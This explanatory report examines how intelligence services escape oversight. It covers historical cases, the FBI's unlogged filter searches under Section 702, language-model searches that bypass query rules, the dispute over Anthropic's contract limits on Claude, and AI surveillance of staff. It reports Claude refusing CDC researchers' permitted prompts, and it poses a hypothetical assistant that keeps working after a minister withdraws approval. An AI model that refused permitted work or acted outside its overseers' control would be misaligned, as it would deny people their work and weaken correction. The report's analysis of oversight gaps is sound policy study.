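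Parliament was supposed to oversee all this through two committees, one for the interception of communications and another for security and counterintelligence. The European Union's *Urgent Reform Priorities* required the country to carry out the Priebe group's recommendations in full. A tracker of the reforms by the think tank EPI, which gives their status at the end of 2015, includes among the required measures that both committees meet immediately and regularly, and that they comply with their legal duty to report. This suggests that the committees had not been working properly.

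The recordings don't make clear whom the service was working for. They included calls by Gruevski's own ministers, which would not obviously have helped him spy on the opposition. Someone inside the service may have collected these calls as insurance, as Montesinos did, or they may have accumulated because recording was easy. The UBK's director resigned in May 2015, and Gruevski gave up the premiership in January 2016 under an agreement the European Union helped broker.

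### South Korea: two agencies, twelve years apart

South Korea's National Intelligence Service interfered in the presidential election of December 2012 without needing secrets about anybody. It used its psychological-warfare unit, whose job was to counter North Korean propaganda. Officers in the unit used false identities to post online comments that favoured the governing party and attacked its opponents. The unit's managers could treat this as part of its mandate if they regarded domestic critics as sympathetic to the North, much as the FBI had once seen communists behind the civil rights movement.

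Eight days before the vote, members of the opposition party followed a tip to the Seoul flat of one of the officers, who locked herself in. Shortly before polling day, the police announced that they had found no evidence of such comments, but prosecutors later found a good deal of it. The courts then disagreed for years about whether the service's director, Won Sei-hoon, had tried to influence the election as well as breaking the ban on political activity. In April 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year sentence for both offences. Nobody has shown how many votes the comments changed, if any.

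Parliament responded with a 2020 law that transferred the service's authority to investigate national-security crimes to the police from January 2024. But in December 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a military agency responsible for catching spies in the armed forces, came under suspicion. An earlier government had disbanded the agency's predecessor in 2018 over its plan for martial law and its surveillance of families bereaved by the Sewol ferry disaster.

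On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Defense Counterintelligence Command sent officers to the National Election Commission. Hong Jang-won, then deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that the command's head, Yeo In-hyung, had phoned him to ask for help locating politicians on an arrest list. Yoon denied ordering any arrests. Members of the National Assembly got past soldiers and police into the chamber and voted within hours to end martial law.

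If Hong's account is right, the conspirators had a list of names but did not know where the people were. They had to call another agency to ask, which created a witness. A single system that could search phone locations across every agency's data would have made the call unnecessary.

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The new government announced plans to dissolve the counterintelligence command and divide up its work. The 2018 reform had given the successor agency much the same tasks as its predecessor, so the success of this attempt will probably depend on who receives those tasks.

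### The four cases compared

| | Italy | Peru | North Macedonia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information or means | General files, and a list of 731 supposed saboteurs | Phone taps, hidden cameras and films of bribery | Recorded calls, including those of ministers | False online identities in 2012; a reported arrest list in 2024 |
| Who directed it | De Lorenzo, even after he had left the service; the president pressed for the 1964 plan | Montesinos, in the president's name | The UBK's leadership; the prime minister's role is disputed | The service's director in 2012; the president in 2024 |
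| Checks that failed | Ministers relied on assurances, and secrecy held back evidence | Congress, the courts and most television | Phone companies had no control, and committees were weak | Police cleared the service before the vote; an earlier reform left the military agency's tasks in place |
| How it came out | Magazines, with help from officers | A tape taken from the service's own archive | Leaked recordings, released by the opposition | A tip to the opposition in 2012; a public declaration in 2024 |
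| What ended it | Inquiries, followed by a reform in 1977 | The government's collapse | Resignations and outside pressure | Criminal convictions after 2012; a vote in parliament in 2024 |

No standing oversight body uncovered the abuse in any of the four countries. Such bodies were more useful afterwards, when they established numbers and dates that the newspapers had got wrong or could not know. Italy's committee came closest to a discovery of its own, with the blank pages in the Achille file.

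Who controlled whom also varied. South Korea's director in 2012 worked for the governing side. Montesinos served his president but also had leverage over him. De Lorenzo is harder to classify, since he acted at the president's request in 1964 but could also still use a service he no longer ran. An inspector who asked only whether a service obeyed the government would have missed at least part of the problem in each country.

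### Cases nobody has found

Historians can study only the abuses that came out, and those are unlikely to be typical. In the earlier illustration, each person who knew about an improper search had a 2 per cent chance of refusing or talking. Suppose 100 services commit abuses that 200 people have to know about, and another 100 commit abuses that only five people have to know about. If either refusing or talking leads to exposure, outsiders will learn of about 98 cases of the first kind and ten of the second. A historian would conclude that the first kind was ten times as common, although the two are equally common.

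The real probabilities are unknown, and Peru shows that a large group can stay silent for years. But the known cases probably over-represent schemes that involved many people, which affects what we can predict about AI from them. Montesinos needed bookkeepers, camera crews and people to transcribe the news. If monitoring AI lets a handful of people capture a service, the closest historical parallels would be among the cases that nobody discovered.

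Exposure and prosecution also depend on whether the people who captured a service have lost power. Peru's Congress obtained the videotapes, and Yoon's commanders were put on trial, because those responsible had fallen from power. Where such people are still in office, they control the service's archive and often the prosecutors as well.

All four cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a secret budget or a direct connection to the phone network leads to abuse. A researcher would also need records from services that had the same opportunity and didn't abuse it, and those services have little reason to publish them. Direct access to the network is therefore a reason for an inspector to ask for an independent log, but it isn't evidence of misuse.

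## FBI search tools that left queries uncounted

In August 2024, US Justice Department lawyers learned that an FBI search tool let agents pull up Americans' messages without the approval, written reason or audit that the law required. The tool was ordinary search software with a drop-down menu, not AI, but it is the best-documented recent case in which software design let surveillance bypass the rules. A monitoring AI would also sit between an analyst and an archive of intercepted messages, and it could let searches bypass the rules in the same way.

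### Section 702 and the query standard

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, let the government target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each one. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted the rules for the whole programme to the surveillance court. If the court approved them, the government could order phone and internet companies to help for up to a year, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

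The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their communications whenever they write to or call a target. The FBI gets only the material that relates to its own national security investigations. In 2025 it received material on about 3 per cent of targets, according to *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. Congress set special limits on the FBI's searches because the bureau also enforces ordinary criminal law.

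The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out a three-part test that a query about a "US person", meaning a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company, must pass. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make the search likely to find some, and frame the search so that it doesn't return other material unnecessarily. The agent must also write those facts down and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve the search first, unless it could help avert a threat to someone's life or safety.

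Suppose an agent learns that an engineer in Chicago has been emailing a foreign intelligence officer. A search for the engineer's address would probably pass. A search for everyone at the engineer's firm would probably fail because it is too broad, and a search for the agent's own landlord would fail all three parts.

### How batch jobs multiplied mistakes

For several years Justice Department reviewers found no serious problem with the FBI's searches. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper ones, many by staff who had misunderstood the standard, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general. Many of these searches were part of "batch jobs", which run a long list of search terms at once, so an agent who pastes in 5,000 names for a bad reason makes 5,000 improper queries.

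The number of improper queries in a year is a poor guide to how many people made mistakes, because one misunderstanding can produce most of them. In March 2017, for instance, the FBI ran more than 70,000 queries connected with security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal institute that wants the FBI to need a judge's approval for these searches, lists baseless searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

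In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its software the following year so that users had to record a justification, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. More controls followed, and in April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) put several of them into law and added others. An FBI lawyer must now approve most batch jobs, and the Justice Department must audit every identified US-person query within 180 days.

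### A falling number that changed its meaning

The FBI's reported queries fell by more than 99 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. Most of the figures in the table come from *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article by Brennan Center staff.

| Reporting year | US-person queries reported | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
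| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches of combined systems that included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | Searches after agents had to opt in to Section 702 data |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Roughly the number of US persons searched for |
| 2024 | 5,518 | The same, without searches made through the filter tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The same, with filter searches missing for at least part of the year |

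The largest drop in queries came when agents had to opt in to searching the intercepts. Before that, an agent looking up a name for a routine case could search them unintentionally because they were included by default. The change probably protected many Americans, but it isn't evidence that agents got better at applying the three-part test.

The next drop, between 2022 and 2023, came partly from a new way of counting. The Record, a news site, has reported that the FBI now counts a repeated query only once. An agent who searched for the Chicago engineer every week for a year would previously have added 52 to the total, but would now add one. The official fact sheet *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026) gives 119,383 queries for 2022 instead of about 200,000, presumably because it applies the new method to that year. If so, the new method accounts for more than half of the apparent drop.

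The FBI used the same method for the last two figures. It reported the rise from 5,518 to 7,413 in a letter to Congress, which Nextgov/FCW covered in *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Searches for evidence that might help clear defendants, which prosecutors must give them, grew much faster than the rest, from 113 to 1,083, according to The American Prospect. If the total includes these searches, they account for about half of the increase. The totals alone don't show why these searches rose. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told the magazine that either the FBI had become much more careful about defendants' rights or agents were misusing the category, and she thought misuse more likely.

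### The advanced filter function

The tool the lawyers discovered in 2024 was called the "advanced filter function". An agent who had retrieved a foreign target's messages could open a list of "participants", the people in contact with that target, and select one to read that person's messages. Court papers quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) describe a drop-down menu or search bar where agents could select an FBI case file or a "facility", which in surveillance law usually means something like a phone number or an email account.

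Suppose the foreign officer in the earlier example has 40 contacts, including the Chicago engineer. If the agent types the engineer's address into the main search box, the agent has to enter a reason and get a supervisor's approval, the system records the search, and auditors later review it. If the agent instead picks the engineer from the list of participants, the same messages may appear without any of those steps.

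The FBI did not treat the selection as a query, but the Justice Department concluded that selecting a participant "resulted in queries of raw information". The FBI seems to have reasoned that the agent had already made a lawful search for the target and was now only narrowing the results. This is understandable, since most people don't think of filtering a spreadsheet as a new search, and the agent could have found the engineer's messages by scrolling. But the FBI's view missed the point of the rule, which is to make an agent justify singling out an American. Selecting the engineer's name singles out the engineer in a way that scrolling past the emails doesn't.

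Every safeguard applied only to searches that the software classified as queries. The Justice Department acknowledged to the court that agents probably got no approval and recorded no reason for searches it did not classify this way. The department's auditors had nothing to review, and the searches did not appear in the published totals.

The FBI kept using the tool during the several months the department took to decide whether the searches were queries. According to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's reporting, the department told the court about the uncounted searches in February 2025 and the FBI switched the tool off in March. The FBI later brought it back with changes that the department had approved. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains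 that the system now records and restricts each use as if it were several separate queries.

It is unclear how long agents had used the tool before August 2024. The Justice Department told the court that it "does not presently have access to historical data" that would show whether the searches met the standard. So nobody can say how many Americans the agents selected from the list or why they selected them.

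The Brennan Center calls this "evasion" of the 2024 law, but no public evidence shows that anyone designed the tool for that purpose. It looks more like the designers added a convenient feature and overlooked its legal effect. The new law may have unintentionally made the problem worse, because from April 2024 typed queries required more paperwork while menu searches still required none. Some agents may have switched to the menu to avoid the paperwork. If so, part of the fall in the 2024 total came from agents switching to uncounted searches.

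### Two favourable reviews and an objection

The inspector general interviewed 26 people from the FBI and the Justice Department and examined the year after RISAA became law. His office found that the FBI no longer appeared to be making improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier. Most of the remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes. But his office warned that one year was too short to conclude that the problem was entirely over.

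PCLOB's staff reached a similar view in April 2026. They put compliance at 98.5 per cent between April and November 2024 and judged that the reforms had helped. They also noted that paperwork and agents' fear of being punished for mistakes had contributed to the fall in queries, and worried that the FBI might miss threats as a result.

The board itself never voted on the report. It needs three members for a quorum and had one, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the board no longer had the independence or the multiple members it was supposed to have. The loss of members is a good reason to check the staff's judgements, but it doesn't make their figures wrong.

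The Brennan Center argues that the FBI can't know its compliance rate if it doesn't know how many searches its agents made. The official fact sheet gives a rate of 98.9 per cent and states that auditors reviewed 100 per cent of US-person queries, but according to its small print, the compliance rate covers only "FBI-identified" queries. The inspector general also relied on oversight reports from the FBI and the Justice Department, so the high rates in different documents do not independently confirm one another.

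In a made-up example, agents make 1,000 recorded queries and 985 follow the rules, a compliance rate of 98.5 per cent. If they also make 250 searches of Americans through a filter, with no approval or written reason, only 985 of 1,250 follow the rules, or 79 per cent. With 1,000 filter searches, the rate drops to 49 per cent. Some of the filter searches might have had an excellent reason, but an auditor would have no record of it.

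The Brennan Center is right that the totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. But the inspector general had good evidence that agents were making fewer mistakes in the searches they recorded, and the rules on batch jobs addressed a cause of the earlier violations. Officials have used this evidence, which covers only recorded queries, to support a claim about all queries. FBI Director Kash Patel told a hearing that the bureau's queries were "over 99 percent compliant", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

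Among the recorded queries, searches that the FBI classes as sensitive, because they concern political, media or religious organisations or prominent people in them, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Their share of the reported total rose from about 4 to 11 per cent. These figures do not show why the searches were made. An agent might search for a politician because foreign hackers are attacking her email or because she has annoyed the president. RISAA bars political appointees from approving such searches, which gives some protection if career officials feel able to refuse.

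### The FBI's own auditors

In 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to set up an Office of Internal Auditing, led by an assistant director. The office proposed policy changes and gave managers almost immediate data on their staff's queries. But it never had enough people. According to the inspector general, it consistently had more than a dozen vacancies.

In March 2025 the FBI told the office's employees that it would become part of the Inspection Division and would no longer be led by an assistant director. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The Justice Department had still not approved the reorganisation when the inspector general reported that October. Auditors inside a larger division, under a more junior head, will probably find it harder to tell the bureau's leaders something they don't want to hear.

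But more staff might not have found the filter tool. The internal auditors and the Justice Department's lawyers were both reviewing every recorded US-person query, which Patel described as a "continuous double audit". The second review could catch problems the first one missed, but neither could catch a search that hadn't been recorded. The inspector general wanted the two offices to duplicate less work, partly so that their oversight could be broader.

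### The secret ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the programme for another year in an opinion that was still secret in late October. Outsiders know about the opinion only from press reports and from senators who have read it. According to the Brennan Center's summary of articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, the court found that the FBI was using another filter tool that did not follow the query rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools.

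The *New York Times* reported that the court had ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, because narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search for that person. It later reported that the Justice Department was appealing. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describes both reports. If they are accurate, the problem extended well beyond one badly designed menu, and the government's lawyers and the court disagreed about what counts as a query.

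The law gave the government 180 days to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. The government had met that deadline in 2025, when ODNI (2025) released the previous March's opinion on 12 September. This time the 13 September deadline passed with no release, as Baratta reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026). On 26 October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the opinion and the names of the officials responsible for the delay. Meanwhile the government was citing its high compliance rate to persuade Congress to renew the law, and the fact sheet with the 98.9 per cent figure is dated two days after the ruling.

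### A law that has lapsed and a programme that continues

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. According to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist with no known experience in national security, was acting intelligence chief. The vote had little to do with search tools.

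Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the law lets existing court orders run until they expire. The March order lasts until 17 March 2027, and the court supervises the programme until then. Phone and internet companies must still cooperate or risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. If Congress does nothing before the order expires, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

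By late November 2026 Congress had not renewed the law. Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress met, while Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. A Republican senator proposed adding renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). In April the House had passed a version that would have the intelligence director's office conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American, but the Senate declined to take it up.

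Monthly reviews would only add another check of the same list of queries unless Congress also defined which searches must be on it. Goitein wants the law to define a query as any search made to find an American's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". That would cover searches made through a drop-down menu, and probably also those made by a language model that fetched someone's messages without an analyst typing their name.

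### What compliance records can show

Query records are good evidence about the searches they cover. They can link an improper search to an agent, a date and a stated reason, and over several years they can show whether a new rule has reduced a particular kind of mistake. The reviews that exposed the FBI's batch jobs depended on these records, and in 2018 the court criticized the bureau partly for keeping too few.

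An inspector can't find a search in the logs if the software never recorded it. The inspector has to begin with the software and find out which of its functions can retrieve messages and whether each one writes to the log. There was also no outside record of searches through the FBI's filter, like the one a phone company can keep of its taps, so the Justice Department had nothing to check the logs against when it looked into the history.

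Even complete records would be weak evidence of motive, because the agent who runs a query also writes the reason for it. Lawful searches aimed at the government's critics would count as compliant. Nothing on the public record suggests that anyone used the FBI's filter for such searches, but nobody can rule it out without the missing data.

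## Conflicting instructions from laws, ministers, agencies and suppliers

The FBI's filter tool escaped the rules because the software didn't count a menu selection as a query. A monitoring AI creates more chances for this kind of mismatch between rules and software, because its instructions come from statutes, executive policy, the agency's own procedures and settings, and the supplier's contract and training. Different people wrote these for different reasons, and many of the surveillance rules are older than language models.

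### Statutes written for typed searches

Faiza Patel argued in Just Security in July 2026 (*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*) that surveillance rules become much weaker when a language model can read a whole archive. Under Section 702, the special limits on retrieving Americans' messages apply when an analyst searches for a particular American, for example by name or email address. But an analyst can ask a model who is organising a protest, and it may return messages from someone who never used the word "protest". Because nobody typed that person's name, the log contains no search for them.

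*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains how this kind of search works. The software converts each message in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest. A message about where the coaches should park on Saturday could therefore match a question about a march.

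Patel sees similar problems with two other rules. Under the first, agencies normally have to delete unreviewed messages after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that they serve a foreign-intelligence purpose. A model could draft these findings faster than any official could read them. Under the second rule, intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to make a recorded request. A model that reads several reports together may work out who USP1 is without a request.

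In 2023 the surveillance court let the NSA exclude "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing means machine actions that identify, label or organise messages without showing information to a person or using it in an investigation. On that basis the court approved a classified NSA system that automatically sorts intercepts into smaller sets, which analysts can open only with a proper query. In 2024, for similar reasons, it approved a CIA tool that mines messages as they arrive.

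By this reasoning, Patel's protest question would count as a query, because the model shows its results to an analyst. The analyst would need a foreign-intelligence purpose and a written reason. But a narrower version of Patel's objection still holds, because the reason would be for asking about the protest, and nobody would have to justify singling out the people whose messages came back.

The note proposes "human observability" as the legal test. Under this test, what happens inside the machine needs no extra scrutiny until it produces something people can observe, such as a name on a no-fly list. The test is workable for privacy but less useful for detecting drift. If the model wrongly ranks a group's messages too low for anyone to read, the error produces nothing observable, so the test is never triggered.

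Both arguments rest on limited evidence. Patel describes what a model could do with the archive, and the note infers from heavily redacted opinions that the agencies' tools resemble a search engine with a language model added.

### British and European exemptions

Britain's intelligence agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences", according to *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which the London campaign group Privacy International published on 3 November 2026. The group's fuller report found that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The Investigatory Powers Act, which governs interception and bulk data, therefore has to provide much of the protection. The group thinks the act has serious gaps on AI and wants clear bans on some uses, especially automated decisions.

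Its legal findings are stronger than its factual ones, because it had little public information about what the agencies do and filled the gaps partly with assumptions based on other countries. An agency exempt from data protection law must still obey other laws, and it still needs a warrant for interception.

The Investigatory Powers Act can be least strict where AI adds most to what agencies can learn. *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) gave conditional support to lighter rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament created such a regime in 2024. Each dataset may be harmless, but a model that combined fifty could reveal a lot about one person. Computer Weekly, reporting on a 2025 panel chaired by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, warned that AI could let investigations cover far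 more people than before.

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. According to the act's preamble, a system built for national security comes under the act if someone also uses it for ordinary law enforcement. If a security service lent its ranking tool to the police for burglary cases, the act would cover that use but not the original one.

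### Executive orders and agency settings

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets American agencies collect communications overseas in bulk, without naming a target or being supervised by a court. The executive branch both writes and enforces the rules for this material. According to Just Security, the FBI has no specific rules for querying it, only a general duty to have a valid purpose and obey the law. An AI assistant that searched this material and Section 702 material together would have to apply two sets of rules to the same query.

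Executive policies can also conflict. The White House has told agencies to adopt AI quickly, while intelligence directives require analysts to give a source for each claim so that readers can check it. Patel doubts that a language model can meet this standard, because its statements come from patterns across its training data and it may give a different answer when asked the same question again. Software that makes the model cite documents from a chosen set might help, but she considers it unproven for this work.

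On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause adds no limit beyond the law. If no statute covers what a language model does with an archive, the clause permits it.

Agency settings are the least public of the four sources. The redacted opinions do reveal that a CIA analyst has to opt in to the automated tool when submitting a query. The FBI's query count fell sharply when it adopted the same default. A default can therefore affect more searches than a written policy, and an agency may be able to change it without telling anyone outside.

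### Anthropic's two restrictions

The NSA is part of the Defence Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, so the department's contracts affect surveillance as well as weapons. The department's intelligence and defence staff have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

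The commercial version of Claude has three layers of limits. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful use, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, but an inspector could ask the agency for them.

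Claude Gov's usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told its representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

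Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. In early March the department completed its designations of the company under two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that such a designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage.

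The government's supporters argue that a supplier should not control lawful military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful uses. The department also considered the surveillance ban unnecessary. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal".

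Anthropic replied that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that one of the two designations violated the statute it was based on.

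On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the statute in Lin's case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, whereas the one before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person". The majority decided that such manipulation required no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that it did, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

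By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. Anthropic later fixed the problem.

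The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the refused contract term.

The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, and the other is permanently blocked (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

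That same day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those bans are much broader than the two in Lin's account of the negotiations.

### Limits set by a company and limits set by law

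There is a serious case against letting a company limit an elected government. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a supplier could tighten its terms for commercial reasons or under pressure from another state. But a government that objects to a published contract term can buy from someone else, so it loses access to a product but none of its powers. This argument is weaker once a service depends on one supplier. The department wanted to keep Claude for up to six more months while it arranged a replacement, which suggests that switching isn't easy.

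The government's objection is stronger against limits a company trains into the model than against limits in a contract. Both sides can read a contract before they sign it, whereas a trained refusal may appear in the middle of an operation, in a situation nobody foresaw. A service could reasonably insist on testing for such refusals, but that doesn't mean the model should have none, because a model that refuses nothing will also carry out unlawful orders.

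Anthropic's claim that existing law is too weak fits the American and British evidence fairly well. Patel points out that the government doesn't count its foreign intelligence programmes as "mass domestic surveillance" because they don't target Americans, even though they collect a great many Americans' messages. The spokesman's assurance could therefore be sincere and still allow a model to read all of those messages. Anthropic's ban could have the same loophole, depending on how the contract defined mass surveillance. The company still supports using its models for foreign intelligence, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*.

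A supplier also has difficulty enforcing a contract when it can't see what its customer does, whereas courts and inspectors can at least demand records. The law covers too little, but a legislature could fix that more easily than a company could police its contract. Patel wants Congress to make agencies demonstrate that their retention, masking and query rules still work when a model is in use. Until a legislature does something like that, a supplier's ban is worth having as a stopgap, though a statute would be much better.

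### One search under different priorities

The head of the hypothetical domestic service orders a search for the organisers of next month's march and their contacts abroad. Nobody types a name, so it is unclear whether the search counts as a query about a citizen, which would need a court order. The minister approves the search in writing, but the supplier's contract forbids profiling people for their political activity. The assistant's response depends on which instruction takes priority.

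| Top priority | What the assistant does | What an inspector might find |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, read by its purpose | Asks for a court order | A blocked request |
| Statute, read by its wording | Finds no bar, so the next instruction in the ranking decides | No court order, whether or not the search ran |
| Minister | Runs the search | The written approval |
| Agency head | Runs the search under the head's logging rules | Possibly no stated reason |
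| Contract, trained into the model | Refuses | A refusal, if the service logs them |
| Contract, on paper only | Runs the search | A breach that the supplier can't see |

Instructions from the statute, the minister, the agency head and the supplier's contract can be ranked in 24 ways. If the assistant reads the statute by its purpose and has been trained to follow the contract's ban, it refuses in the 12 rankings that put the statute or the contract first. If it reads the statute by its wording, the statute gives it no reason to refuse, so it refuses only in the 8 rankings that put the contract above both the minister and the agency head. If the ban is also written in the contract but not trained in, as Anthropic's was, the assistant never refuses.

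These counts show that a ranking alone settles very little. Someone also has to decide how the assistant reads the statute and whether to build the contract into the software. The counts aren't probabilities, because designers wouldn't choose a ranking at random.

Now suppose the minister withdraws her approval a week later. If the assistant ranks her above the agency head, it stops. If it ranks the agency head first, it continues, and the service has begun to operate outside government control even though its software is working as configured.

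Designers could instead have the system run the search only if no instruction forbids it. That would protect the organisers, but it would also let a supplier block an inquiry into a march that a foreign intelligence service really was funding.

### From documents to behaviour

Documents are good evidence of what each principal wanted and when. The emails in the Anthropic case show that the two sides exchanged draft clauses for three months, so it is hard to call the dispute a misunderstanding. Documents can also reveal a gap before anyone exploits it, as the NSA's definition of processing does.

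The documents are much weaker evidence of what the software does. Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone meant Claude to obstruct the CDC's researchers, yet it refused some of their prompts. According to Just Security, AI companies concede that they have no reliable way to look inside a working model and check its reasoning. An inspector who had all four documents from the hypothetical service would know that the instructions for the march search conflicted. To learn which one the assistant follows, the inspector would have to run the search several times on the service's own system, changing one instruction at a time.

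## AI used to watch the state's own officials

The officials who work with a monitoring AI every day may be the first to notice that it has started to serve the wrong purpose. If their service also uses AI to read its own staff's messages, whoever runs that software can find out who has noticed. Suppose an analyst tells a colleague in an internal chat that a search looks illegal. The head of the service could read her message that same afternoon, before she has complained through any legal channel.

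A director who wants staff to carry out an unlawful order could use such software to find the people likely to refuse or report it, and then frighten or remove them. In the earlier illustration, 200 people each had a 2 per cent chance of refusing or talking, so the chance that at least one would do so was about 98 per cent. If fear of monitoring cut each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the overall chance would drop to 33 per cent with all 200 still in their jobs. Removing people can be even more effective. If only ten of the 200 would ever refuse or talk, each with a 33 per cent chance, the overall chance is again about 98 per cent, and transferring those ten would reduce it to zero.

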